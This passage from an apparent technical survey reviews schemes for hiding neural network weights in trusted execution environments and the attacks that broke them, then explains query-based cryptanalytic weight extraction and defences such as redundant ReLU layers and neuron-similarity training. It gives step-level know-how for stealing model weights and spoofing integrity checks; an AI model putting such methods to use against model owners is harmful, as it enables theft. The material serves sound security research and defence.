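Wang and colleagues used the directions to attack five earlier schemes, including TSQP and TransLinkGuard. Their surrogate models were on average 1.67 times as accurate as those of a thief without access to the owner's weights. This ratio was 1.70 when the weights were fully exposed and 1.10 when ArrowCloak protected them.

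Wang and colleagues also argued that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving learning with errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers use as a basis for encryption schemes. In LWE, the attacker must recover secret numbers from linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Wang and colleagues rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in this form, treating the changes made by fine-tuning as the errors.

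*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) showed that writing the problem of breaking ArrowCloak in the form of LWE does not prove that ArrowCloak is secure, because easy problems can also be written in the form of hard ones. A proof would have to show that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. LWE also requires errors that are independent of the other numbers in the equations, but in ArrowCloak both the errors and the masked table depend on the owner's weights.

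Liu and colleagues then broke ArrowCloak itself, using the fact that all its columns contain the same v. They used only the public model and the masked weights, and sent no queries to the owner's model. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. On a task that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, their reconstruction of BERT, a small language model, gave the same answer as the original on 99.54% of test inputs. The attack on that model took less than 12 seconds.

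The obvious repair is to use more secret columns, which raises the rank of the mask. Liu and colleagues tested this on the same BERT model and calculated how much arithmetic it would give the TEE:

| Rank of the mask | TEE arithmetic, compared with running all protected layers in the TEE | Agreement between surrogate and original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.54% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.53% |
| 128 | 25% | 90.02% |
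| 256 | 50% | 74.43% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.05% |

Agreement of 48% is about what guessing between two possible answers would give, so the stronger mask does eventually work. But it works only at a rank where the TEE could have run the layers itself, which is the same problem as with the fully random mask.

In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack on the common form of masking. They tested it on a vision transformer, BERT and two Qwen2.5 language models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights. They assumed the thief had the public model and labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the training set. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten combinations of model and task.

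| Mask | Surrogate trained directly from the masked weights | Surrogate after Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 39.61% | 90.54% |
| LoRO | 41.07% | 90.63% |
| TSQP | 40.46% | 90.53% |
| TransLinkGuard | 41.04% | 90.59% |
| ArrowCloak | 40.97% | 90.33% |
| All four kinds together | 39.69% | 89.97% |

A thief with the unmasked weights averaged 91.11%, and one with only the public model and the labelled data averaged 62.51%. The masks gave almost no protection, and the full combination was barely better than a single mask.

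The middle column helps explain why these schemes looked secure. Designers commonly tested them against a naive attack, in which the thief simply continues training from the masked weights, and that thief does worse than one who throws the weights away.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Zhou and colleagues ran each attack only once. All the tasks involve choosing from a fixed list of answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a stolen chatbot would write. The thief without weights also seems to do surprisingly badly. The larger Qwen model reached only 69.53% on the film reviews, a two-way choice, after training on up to about 670 labelled examples. A more careful thief might do better, and then even a perfect mask would protect less than the gap suggests. These doubts don't make the masks look more effective, though, because surrogates built from the masked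 weights came within about a percentage point of those built from an unprotected model.

### Refreshed masks and precomputed noise

Many schemes replace their masks regularly so that a thief cannot study one mask for long. Zhou and colleagues found that this can help the thief. The mask changes from one copy of a layer to the next but the owner's weights don't, so a thief who records several copies can compare them to separate the weights from the mask. Collapse relies on such comparisons. Keeping the same mask isn't safe either, since Liu and colleagues needed only one masked copy of each layer to attack ArrowCloak.

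Another weakness is the data sent between the TEE and the graphics chip. In TransLinkGuard, the TEE shuffles a layer's inputs into a secret order before sending them out. A thief who could compare the inputs before and after shuffling could work out the order, so the TEE first adds random noise m to them. The graphics chip's result then contains an unwanted term, mW, which the TEE has to subtract. If the noise is completely new each time, computing mW takes a full multiplication by W, which the TEE was supposed to avoid.

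Designers get around this by preparing the noise in advance. At startup the TEE generates a fixed set of K noise lists, m₁ to m_K, and stores the effect of each one, mᵢW. For every input it then draws new random coefficients αᵢ and uses

m = α₁m₁ + … + α_K m_K, with the effect mW = α₁(m₁W) + … + α_K(m_K W).

The result looks different every time and takes very little computation. But the noise stays within the same K directions even when the coefficients change, so it has the same flaw as a low-rank mask. Some combinations of the input numbers never contain noise, and a thief who watches enough inputs can work out which.

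*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) used this to recover the secret orders and the weights of a system like TransLinkGuard. Recovering one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about 6 minutes, and the attack also worked at the scale of models with 405 billion weights. It needs no public model, so models trained from scratch are also vulnerable.

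The same shortcut undermines a check that Soter and TSQP use to detect tampering with the graphics chip. The TEE mixes test inputs with known answers into the real inputs, and treats a wrong answer as a sign of tampering. Soter builds all its tests from 10 prepared inputs. Saini and colleagues could tell the tests from the real inputs, so an attacker could answer the tests correctly and falsify all the other results.

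### Mixing rows and columns

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the masks they had broken. It mixes the columns of the weight matrix, which changes their directions, so that no exposed column corresponds to a single original. Each new column combines only two original ones to limit the added computation.

For example, the owner could replace the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3) with their sum, (7, 1), and twice the first plus three times the second, (18, −1). The column (7, 1) lies at 45° to both originals, so its direction no longer identifies either. For a word represented as (2, 1), the graphics chip returns 15 and 35. The TEE recovers the true outputs as 3·15 − 35 = 10 and 35 − 2·15 = 5.

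The full design blends the rows in the same way. If M_W is the secret table that mixes the columns and M_X the one that mixes the rows, the graphics chip receives

M_X⁻¹(W + L + S)M_W.

The TEE mixes the inputs with M_X before sending them, which cancels the M_X⁻¹ in front of the weights. It then undoes M_W and removes the contributions of L and S.

Collapse's surrogates averaged 62.23% accuracy against this design, about the same as a thief gets without the owner's weights. The mask is no slower than ArrowCloak, taking 903 ms for one block of BERT compared with 923 ms. The graphics chip accounted for only about 5 ms of the 903 ms, and most of the rest went on transferring data and removing the masks. The prototype ran Python inside the TEE, so a better implementation would probably be faster.

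The results behind the average are uneven. On the film reviews, the smaller Qwen model's surrogate reached 66.94% with the masked weights and 51.17% without them, so the masked weights may still have helped. In other tests, using the weights gave much worse results than ignoring them. A thief who kept the better surrogate in each of the nine tests would average 65.6%, compared with 62.4% without the weights.

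More importantly, Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new mask. Collapse looks for exposed columns that each come from one original, and the new mask was designed to remove them. An adaptive attack might instead exploit the small number of columns in each blend. They left such attacks to future work and claim no formal guarantee. ArrowCloak looked equally good in August 2025, when the only attack tried on it was the one it was designed to stop, and it was broken a year later.

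### Heavier masks

GroupCover, the method MirageNet was compared with, sorts the columns into groups and blends all the columns within each group. This more thorough mixing hides the columns' directions better, but the system is slower because the TEE has to carry out real matrix multiplications to undo it. Zhou and colleagues point out that the public model may show which columns belong together, because GroupCover groups columns by how close they are to one another and fine-tuning changes them very little.

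MOSAIC, another 2026 design, masks the weights so heavily that they take up far more space. *Maverick* (2026) reports a test with a language model of 72 billion weights. The masked weights filled about 290 GB and needed three untrusted H200 graphics chips in addition to a trusted one. The untrusted chips took 479 ms for each token generated. Maverick's own server took 22 ms, but it protects only the user's data and leaves the weights readable.

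*SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly describes existing masks with security guarantees as slow and the fast ones as insecure. It proposes a scheme meant to be both fast and secure. An owner considering this or any other new mask should check whether anyone outside the design team has tried to break it.

### Choosing which weights to protect

TensorShield reduces the cost by protecting fewer weights. It divides the model into tensors, which are individual blocks of weights such as the table for one layer, and leaves the less valuable ones in the open. Earlier systems made this choice by position, shielding the first or last few layers. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, instead give each tensor k a score:

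Iₖ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ ] × [ 1 − cos(f(owner's model), f(public model)) ].

The first bracket estimates how much the latest changes to the tensor's n weights affected the training error L. Used alone, it can favour weights that a thief could easily train again or download. The second bracket corrects for this by comparing the owner's model with the public one. The function f is Grad-CAM, a method that maps the parts of an input on which a network's decision depends. If both models' decisions depend on the same parts, the second bracket is close to zero and the tensor gets a low score.

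The owner then simulates a thief who copies the exposed tensors, replaces the protected ones with public weights, and trains the resulting surrogate on less than 1% of the data. The owner protects enough tensors to keep this surrogate within about one percentage point of what a thief could achieve if the whole model were in the TEE.

Sun and colleagues report that TensorShield protects a model almost as well as shielding all of it, while running 5.85 times as fast on average as systems that do so, and up to 25.35 times as fast. The protection result depends on the simulated thief being as good as a real one. TensorShield runs some of the chosen tensors inside the TEE, but masks others and runs them on ordinary hardware when that is faster. The masked tensors are only as safe as the mask, so an owner should now keep them in the TEE.

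The private part of a language model is often small and easy to identify, because many owners fine-tune by adding LoRA adapters to a public model that they leave unchanged. A common design puts all the adapters in the TEE, but the constant traffic between the TEE and the untrusted hardware makes it slow. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) shields only selected adapters to reduce this delay. As with TEESlice, the public weights need no mask.

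### When a protected graphics chip makes masking unnecessary

All these schemes are designed for graphics chips whose memory the thief can read. If the chip has its own TEE, the thief can't read its memory, so the owner can load the real weights. Asad and Grunseid describe how this works on Nvidia's server chips. The hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the graphics chips, and protects the weights, the user's prompts and the intermediate results throughout the computation. The chip releases its session keys only after a successful attestation, a check in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software it has loaded. An owner who sends a model to a customer's server can require this check before handing over the key to the weights.

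Graphics chips usually lose only a few percent of their speed in protected mode, while most masks slow a model down more. LoRO, one of the faster masks, adds 49% to the running time. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the loss from protected mode is close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Models with around 70 billion weights need protected graphics chips, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), because an ordinary processor's TEE cannot move data through memory fast enough. Side channels remain a risk with either approach.

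An owner whose customers have such servers therefore has little reason to mask anything. Designers developed the masks for phones, cars and most personal computers, which still lack protected graphics chips. On a phone, the closest substitute is to share the accelerator with the secure world, as TZ-LLM (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does. If the device offers neither option, it is safer to keep the private weights few enough to fit in the TEE and to treat anything behind a mask that takes little computation as public.

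## Inserting redundant ReLU layers against weight recovery by queries

A thief who cannot read the weights of a small ReLU network can still calculate them almost exactly from its answers to queries. In 2020, Chabanne and colleagues proposed making this harder by inserting redundant layers, which pass their input on almost unchanged but add false traces of neurons switching on and off. They did not try an extraction attack on a protected network, and such attacks have since become much more powerful.

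### How a jump in slope reveals a neuron's weights

Consider a network with two inputs and one neuron:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Where 2x₁ + x₂ is less than 1, the neuron is off and the output is zero, so the slope is (0, 0). Where 2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, the neuron is on and f = 6x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, so the slope is (6, 3). A thief who measures the slope on both sides of the switch sees it jump by (6, 3). From this jump, the thief can tell that the incoming weights are in the ratio 2:1, but can't separate them from the outgoing weight of 3.

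The thief can find the switch with only a few queries. Along the line x₂ = 0, the output is 0 at x₁ = 0 and 9 at x₁ = 2, and the thief measures slopes of 0 and 6 there with queries close to those two points. If exactly one neuron switches in between, the output follows y = 0 up to some point and y = 6x₁ − 3 after it. These lines meet at x₁ = 0.5, so the thief queries (0.5, 0) to check that the output is 0. If it isn't, several neurons switch in the interval, and the thief divides it and tries again.

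The thief can also use the critical point (0.5, 0) to find the bias b. The neuron's sum is zero there, so with weights of (2, 1), 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 0 + b = 0. This gives b = −1, and the thief now has the neuron's signature.

Other active neurons don't affect the measured jump, because they contribute the same slope on both sides of the switch. If they add 4x₁ to the output, the slope changes from (4, 0) to (10, 3), still a jump of (6, 3).

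However, the thief can't tell from the jump on which side the neuron is active. If the neuron were ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂ + 1) instead, it would be active where the original is inactive, and the slope would go from (−6, −3) to (0, 0), again a jump of (6, 3). In a one-neuron network, the thief can tell because the output is flat on the inactive side, but in a larger network neither side is usually flat. The thief therefore needs a separate step to find each neuron's sign, that is, whether the true weights point the same way as the signature or the opposite way.

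### Recovering a network layer by layer

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, turned these measurements into an attack on networks with several layers. They treated the network as a cipher and its weights as the key, and borrowed the codebreaker's method of comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. The attack recovers one layer at a time:

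1. Search along random lines for critical points, without knowing which neuron or layer each one belongs to.
2. At each point, measure the jump in slope and work out the signature that a neuron in the current layer would need to cause it.
3. Group the points whose signatures agree. Points from one neuron in the current layer agree, while points from deeper layers usually give unrelated results.
4. Find the signs.
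5. Use the recovered weights to compute the layer's outputs for any input, treat those outputs as the inputs of the next layer, and start again.

After the first layer, the thief can recover only part of a signature from each point. If a neuron in the previous layer is off at that point, the weight leading from it has no effect, so the thief cannot measure it. The thief therefore combines points where different neurons are on. Suppose one point gives (2, 1, ?, 4) and another gives (6, 3, 9, ?). Multiplying the first list by three makes its first two weights match those in the second, so the full signature is (6, 3, 9, 12).

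Small errors also grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They therefore used extra critical points to refine each layer before recovering the next.

The attack's largest target had one hidden layer and 100,480 parameters (weights and biases). Copying it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003. The deepest target had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

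The signs were the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. They were easy to find when the layers shrank steadily from input to output, but most useful networks have a layer wider than the input. For those networks, the attack had to try every combination of signs, or 2ⁿ trials for a layer of n neurons. That is 1,024 trials for ten neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

The attack also assumed conditions that favored the thief, who knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received unrounded scores that the owner had computed with 64-bit precision.

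### Attacks on deeper and convolutional networks

In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to recover signs in polynomial time, so the work no longer doubles with each extra neuron. Their method, the neuron wiggle, nudges the input in the direction that changes one neuron's value most. If the neuron is on, the output should change noticeably, and if it is off, its ReLU blocks the change. They recovered nearly all the signs in a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters.

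In that experiment, the researchers assumed that a thief already had the signatures. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, report that Foerster and colleagues then tried the whole attack and got stuck recovering the signatures. After more than 36 hours, they had still not recovered the fourth layer of a network with only 16 neurons per layer. They also found many neurons whose signs remained uncertain no matter how many points they tested.

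Liu and colleagues found that the equations for the weights caused part of the trouble. When few neurons are active in the earlier layers, the thief cannot vary the inputs of a deeper layer independently, so several sets of weights fit the measurements equally well. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of the critical points gave a unique answer. By pairing points, the researchers could use at least 90% of them. They also combined two methods of finding signs, so they no longer had to try every combination of signs.

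These changes made it possible to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using only queries. The copy's relative error was at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. The networks were tiny, with only eight neurons in each hidden layer.

Weight recovery by queries was extended to convolutional networks in 2026. A convolution is equivalent to an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so the basic method carries over. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of neighbours, makes recovery harder. It hides the critical points of neurons that are not the largest in their group, and it adds other jumps in slope where two neighbours tie.

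Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, used the ties to infer the kernel's weights. If a kernel [a, b] gives two equal neighbouring outputs on the row of pixels (5, 3, 4), then 5a + 3b = 3a + 4b, so b = 2a and the kernel must be a multiple of [1, 2]. The bias cancels because it is the same on both sides, so the thief still needs at least one ordinary critical point to find the bias.

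Chen and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet-5. They recovered both convolutional layers and 93.33% of the weights in the first ordinary layer, using about 166 million queries. The missing weights belonged to neurons that rarely or never switch. They recovered everything in a reduced version of LeNet-5 with one ordinary hidden layer of 20 neurons.

The thief no longer needs to know a convolutional network's architecture either. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) inferred it from the pattern of zeros in the recovered signatures. If a neuron's non-zero weights form a 5 × 5 square in the picture, it belongs to a convolutional layer with a 5 × 5 kernel, and the distance between neighbouring squares shows how far the kernel moves at each step. A neuron with non-zero weights everywhere belongs to an ordinary layer. They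 identified the architecture of every network they tested, using a few additional queries.

Carlini and colleagues had expected that any activation function that isn't piecewise linear would prevent their attack. Other researchers have since extended weight recovery to some of those functions, so replacing ReLU is not a dependable defence.

### Attacks that need only the label

Many services return only the winning class, so the thief can't measure slopes. But the thief can still find the border between two classes, for example by blending a picture of a dog with one of a car until the label flips. The border is straight as long as no neuron switches, and it bends where it crosses a neuron's switching boundary, the set of all that neuron's critical points. The thief can therefore use bends instead of jumps in slope to find critical points.

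The first attack of this kind, in 2024, took exponential time. In 2025, Carlini and a different group of co-authors presented one that takes polynomial time in theory, but its running time in practice is disputed for three reasons.

One is the work of sorting the bends by neuron, which the running times reported for the 2025 experiments exclude. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that sorting just 2,000 bends with the original method takes about 847 hours. They reduced this to about a minute by estimating each neuron's direction from a single bend and comparing the estimates.

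The published code also uses information that a thief would not have. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) list six places where the code reads the network's exact slopes, class scores, hidden values or true weights. On one small network, the code accepted 142 of 256 weight directions, but only 24 when they stopped it from reading the gap between the class scores.

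Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, show that a single neuron that almost never switches off can halt the attack. The neuron's output affects the next layer, but the thief doesn't find the bend where it switches, which would reveal its weights. Finding an input that switches it off can take exponentially many queries as the network gets deeper. Ito et al. propose recovering the neuron's effect from bends in the following layer instead.

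Even so, label-only attacks now work on small networks without privileged access. In a network with four hidden layers, Chen and colleagues recovered the first two layers and 26 of the 64 neurons in the third. They also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5 in 12.65 hours.

That attack took about 2.1 billion queries to find 2,572 parameters, while Knockoff Nets needed 60,000 to imitate a far larger network. For most online services, limiting queries therefore hinders exact weight recovery much more than imitation.

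### Adding false switching boundaries

All these attacks depend on finding critical points and assigning them to the right neurons. In the one-neuron example, the switching boundary is the straight line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. A second-layer neuron's boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary, and deeper boundaries bend more often. Chabanne and colleagues wanted to add neurons that do nothing useful but have boundaries of their own, so that the thief would have more points to sort and more layers to recover.

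The redundant layers form a small convolutional network, which the owner inserts between two layers of the original network. It takes 256 of the earlier layer's outputs and arranges them in a 16 × 16 square. Four convolutional layers with 5 × 5 kernels then process the square, with a ReLU after each. The remaining outputs go straight to the next original layer. The first three redundant layers have two channels each and the last has one, so the four layers have only 300 weights in total. But each kernel applies at all 256 positions, so the layers contain 1,792 neurons, each with a potential false boundary.

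Convolutional networks are good at learning to copy their input. In earlier work by other researchers, a convolutional network trained on a single handwritten digit learned to copy other pictures too, whereas fully connected networks returned noisy images. Two channels are enough to copy any number, positive or negative, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The owner doesn't have to retrain the original network. Chabanne and colleagues train the redundant networks separately, on 10,000 square grids of random numbers between 0 and 1, and the owner can then pick those that reduce accuracy least. The researchers also suggest that a server could swap redundant networks between queries and insert them in different places, but they didn't test this.

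### Why an exact copy adds no useful boundary

A redundant layer can copy its input perfectly and still give the thief nothing extra to sort. Consider

ReLU(x + 10) − 10.

The function ReLU(x + 10) − 10 equals x for every x above −10. The neuron has a switching boundary at x = −10, but the layer's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so no query reaches it. Training tends to produce solutions like this because a large bias that keeps every ReLU switched on makes it easy for the layer to copy its input to its output.

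A false boundary is also useless if it coincides with a real one. For example, applying ReLU a second time changes nothing, so ReLU(ReLU(2x − 1)) still switches only at x = 0.5. A false boundary that is parallel and very close to a real one is almost as useless, since the thief may not notice that there are two.

Chabanne and colleagues therefore train the redundant network to make a slightly wrong copy. For each of the 256 positions, they draw a random number from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, then add these fixed numbers to the training targets. Large biases could absorb some of this noise by shifting everything, which would only move the old boundaries sideways, so they either limit the biases to a combined size of 0.05 or remove them.

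Without biases, the network cannot reproduce the noisy target exactly, because an input of all zeros always gives an output of zero, while the target for that input is the noise. Chabanne and colleagues expect training to compensate by changing the kernels, so that the error varies with the input and the new boundaries cross the old ones at an angle. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.2x₂) is close to a copy of x₁ when x₂ is small. Its boundary, x₁ = 0.2x₂, passes through the point (0.1, 0.5), well inside the range of inputs.

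But the noisy target is a weak constraint. A convolutional layer uses the same kernel and bias at every position, so it can hardly learn a different random number for each, except near the edges. Elsewhere, the best it can do is add the average of the noise, and the average of 256 such numbers is typically only about 0.01. Values that have already passed through a ReLU are never negative, so a kernel with a 1 in the centre and zeros around it copies them exactly, with no bias and no new boundary. Training may stop at some other solution, but the target does little to push it towards one.

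Batch normalisation is a more direct remedy. Some of the redundant networks apply it before every ReLU, which recentres the values around zero. About half the values are then negative, so the neurons do switch between active and inactive on ordinary inputs. But batch normalisation also adds a learned constant to each channel, which the owner would have to restrict as well to stop it from acting as a bias.

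### The tests on LeNet

Chabanne and colleagues protected two versions of LeNet trained on the MNIST digits, one plain and one with batch normalisation. In most tests, they inserted one redundant network after the second convolutional layer, either before or after that layer's ReLU.

To check whether the boundaries had moved, they used adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They took the first 200 test pictures and shifted every pixel in steps of 0.05, in the direction that increased the original network's error, until that network misclassified the picture. They then counted how many of the altered pictures the protected network classified correctly. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for redundant networks with small biases and the second is for those with none.

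| Original network | Position | Batch normalisation in the redundant layers | Accuracy after protection | Adversarial examples that stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 98.78% | After ReLU | No | 98.69% / 98.70% | 24.5% / 19% |
| Plain, 98.78% | After ReLU | Yes | 98.50% / 98.67% | 28% / 22% |
| Normalised, 99.11% | After ReLU | No | 99.24% / 99.14% | 17.5% / 14% |
| Normalised, 99.11% | After ReLU | Yes | 99.18% / 99.15% | 17% / 12% |
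| Normalised, 99.11% | Before ReLU | No | 96.64% / 98.13% | 37.5% / 39% |
| Normalised, 99.11% | Before ReLU | Yes | 99.05% / 99.16% | 27.5% / 14% |

Ten of the twelve protected networks had accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of the original's. The other two lost 0.98 and 2.47 points, and the most adversarial examples failed on those two. When several redundant networks were inserted at once, up to 43% of the adversarial examples failed, while accuracy stayed at 98.89% or higher.

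These tests do not show that the defence hinders theft. Adversarial examples depend on the borders between classes, which can move without any new switching boundary. Suppose a picture is a single number x, and a network gives "seven" a score of x and "one" a constant score of 0.5. The border is then at x = 0.5, so an altered picture at 0.52 counts as a seven. Adding 0.1 to the score for "one" moves the border to 0.6 and undoes the attack without changing any neuron. The alterations in the experiment were especially easy to undo because the researchers stopped at the first step that fooled the original network.

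The results also don't match the theory. Batch normalisation should make the redundant neurons switch more often, but it raised the share of failed examples in only two of the six comparisons. For the networks protected before the ReLU and without biases, it cut the share from 39% to 14%. The share of failed examples seems to reflect how much the redundant layers disturb the network's answers, not how many boundaries they add.

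An owner could measure the boundaries directly by counting the critical points along random lines through the input space, with and without the redundant layers. If the count rises, the owner could then run a current extraction attack on both versions and compare the queries used, the time taken and the number of weights recovered.

### What the extra layers would cost a thief now

When Chabanne and colleagues wrote, the search for signs took exponential time, so each extra layer seemed to add an enormous amount of work. A redundant layer with 512 neurons would have 2⁵¹² combinations of signs if the neurons were independent. But in a convolutional layer, all positions in a channel share one kernel and therefore one sign, so a thief who recognises a redundant layer with two channels as convolutional has only four combinations to try. With polynomial-time sign recovery, even a thief who doesn't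 recognise it avoids the exponential search.

The extra boundaries should not add much sorting either. The LeNet-5 that Chen and colleagues attacked has 6,508 ReLU neurons, so another 1,792 would add about 28%. The number of critical points might rise by a similar amount if the new neurons switched as often as the old ones.

Some evidence supports Chabanne and colleagues' idea that foreign critical points confuse an attack. Liu and colleagues found in *Navigating the Deep* that points from deeper layers can agree with one another, which Carlini and colleagues had believed would almost never happen. They agree when they belong to the same deeper neuron and the same neurons are on in the layers between. The thief then mistakes the deeper neuron for one in the current layer.

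Liu and colleagues also found ways to remove points that come from deeper layers. They predict where a neuron's boundary should continue if the neuron is in the current layer, then query the network at up to 100 places to check. If the boundary bends where the recovered layers would not bend it, the point comes from a deeper layer. They also discard groups of points that are small, incomplete or often matched by points known to be deeper.

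The problem nearly disappears in wide networks. An attack on the fourth layer of a network with 256 neurons per layer produced 189 groups of more than two points. Only three of these groups came from deeper layers, and each had at most four points, while 157 of the 189 had at least 20.

The added depth is a better argument for the defence. Early attacks failed around the fourth layer, so four redundant layers near the input would have protected most of the real weights from them. Four layers is also half the depth that Liu and colleagues reached with their tiny networks. The values that bypass the redundant layers may also hinder an attack, because attacks usually rely on each layer taking input only from the one before it. The thief would have to carry those values forward as possible inputs to later layers, much as Ito and colleagues do for neurons that never switch off.

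However, the position that Chabanne and colleagues mainly tested does not take advantage of depth. The attacks work from the input towards the output, so a redundant network after the second convolutional layer leaves both convolutional layers exposed. These layers make up LeNet's whole feature extractor, the part a thief would want to reuse, and Chen and colleagues have since recovered them from an unprotected LeNet-5. Inserting the redundant network after the first layer would protect more of the weights. When Chabanne and colleagues tried this, neither the accuracy nor the adversarial examples changed much, so their own measure does not show that it helps.

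A thief who recovers all the layers doesn't need to tell the redundant ones from the real ones, because the resulting network behaves like the protected model and has nearly the original accuracy. Owners who also want to hide the architecture gain a little, because the stolen network contains four layers that aren't part of the original design. But the redundant layers together produce an output close to their input, so a thief could look for layers that can be removed without much effect on the network's answers. A thief who trains a surrogate on the protected model's answers can ignore the redundant layers.

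The untested idea of swapping redundant networks between queries may be more promising. An extraction attack compares answers to nearly identical inputs, and a swap would change those answers for reasons unrelated to the inputs. But a thief could repeat queries to average out the differences, or measure slopes over longer distances. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second approach has already defeated another defence, in which the owner rounds the scores. The paper calls a 2025 method, which trains neurons to have similar weights, the first dedicated defence against these attacks, although redundant layers came five years earlier.

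### Parasite and physical side channels

Parasite is a version of this idea for physical side channels. It is meant to counter a thief who takes physical measurements while a chip multiplies known inputs by secret weights. Such a thief typically guesses a weight, predicts how the measurements should vary with the inputs, and keeps the guess that fits best. *Double Strike* (2026), which attacks side-channel defences based on approximate computation, lists Parasite among earlier countermeasures.

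A redundant layer in front of the first real layer could interfere with this, because the thief would no longer know exactly which numbers the chip multiplies by the secret weights. If the redundant layer stays the same, the thief can recover its weights first, since its inputs are known, and then move on to the real layer. Changing the layer at random for each run would be harder to overcome, as long as the thief cannot work out which version is running. An owner considering this defense should test it on real measurements from the target chip, because resistance to queries is weak evidence of what the chip leaks.

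## Changing single neurons: similar weights and neurons that cancel out

Redundant layers give a thief more neurons to sort. Two other defences keep the network's layers and change the neurons inside them. Train to Defend makes the neurons in a layer similar so that a thief with query access cannot tell them apart, but in November 2026 a new attack overcame the main obstacle it created. MimosaNet targets a thief who already has the weights and wants to alter them to hide the theft. It makes the network fail after even a tiny change, but it depends on neurons that a thief can probably find and merge. Thieves can also use such neurons to erase an owner's watermark.

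### Training neurons to resemble one another

An extraction attack measures the jump in slope at many critical points and then has to work out which points belong to the same neuron. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, reasoned that this only works if the neurons differ, so they changed the training to make them alike. Their method minimises

L = L_task + λ Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where L_task is the usual training error, wᵢ and wⱼ are the incoming weights of two neurons in the same layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two neurons with the weights (2, 1) and (2, 3) add 0² + 2² = 4 to the sum. Two neurons with the weights (2, 1) and (2, 1.1) add only 0.01.

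The owner can penalise every pair of neurons in a layer or a random selection of pairs, such as 14 of the 28 that eight neurons form. Kurian and Aysu think protecting the first layer is enough, because attacks recover one layer at a time. The finished network is no larger or slower than before.

To see why similar weights might blur a measurement, consider two neurons that both feed the output:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 5 · ReLU(2x₁ + 1.1x₂ − 1.02)

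If only the first neuron switches between two measurements, the slope jumps by (6, 3), which gives the correct ratio of 2:1. If both neurons switch, the jump is (6, 3) + (10, 5.5) = (16, 8.5), and the thief gets a ratio of about 1.88:1, which is wrong for both neurons. Kurian and Aysu expected similar neurons to switch together for almost any input, so the thief would see only combined jumps.

The derivation uses two neurons with identical weights, but the argument fails in that case. The jump would be 8 · (2, 1) = (16, 8), which gives the correct ratio. Two neurons with the same weights and bias also compute the same function as a single neuron with their combined outgoing weight, so a thief who mistakes them for one neuron loses nothing. The defence therefore needs neurons that are similar enough to switch together but different enough for the mixture to mislead the thief.

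Training can also lower the penalty just by shrinking the weights. If the first layer's weights and biases become ten times smaller and the next layer's weights grow to compensate, a first-layer penalty falls to a hundredth of its value, while the answers and signatures stay the same. In one protected network, the first layer's weights lay between −0.2 and 0.2, compared with −2.5 and 2.5 in the unprotected version, so some of the apparent similarity may just be shrinkage.

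### The 48-hour test

Kurian and Aysu tested the method on 13 small networks from earlier work on extraction, seven trained on MNIST digits and six on random data. The existing attack recovered the unprotected versions in 14 minutes to 4 hours. The researchers stopped the attack on the protected versions after 48 hours, when it had recovered none of them. Earlier work had used a limit of 36 hours.

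On the MNIST networks, accuracy changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points, rising in three networks and falling in four. But all seven were poor classifiers to begin with (70.34% to 91.48% accuracy), so the experiment is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a good one's accuracy.

Because a time limit is an arbitrary standard, Kurian and Aysu also derived a probability that the attack succeeds, defined as the share of possible inputs for which one of two neurons is on and the other is off. For a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, this probability fell from 0.74 to 0.0017 for the least similar pair in the first layer. But the thief searches for the exact place where a neuron switches and measures just on either side of it, so a probability based on random inputs is not a good measure of the attack's success. The formula also leaves out the biases. Two neurons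 with the same weights and different biases switch at different places, yet the formula gives them a success probability of zero.

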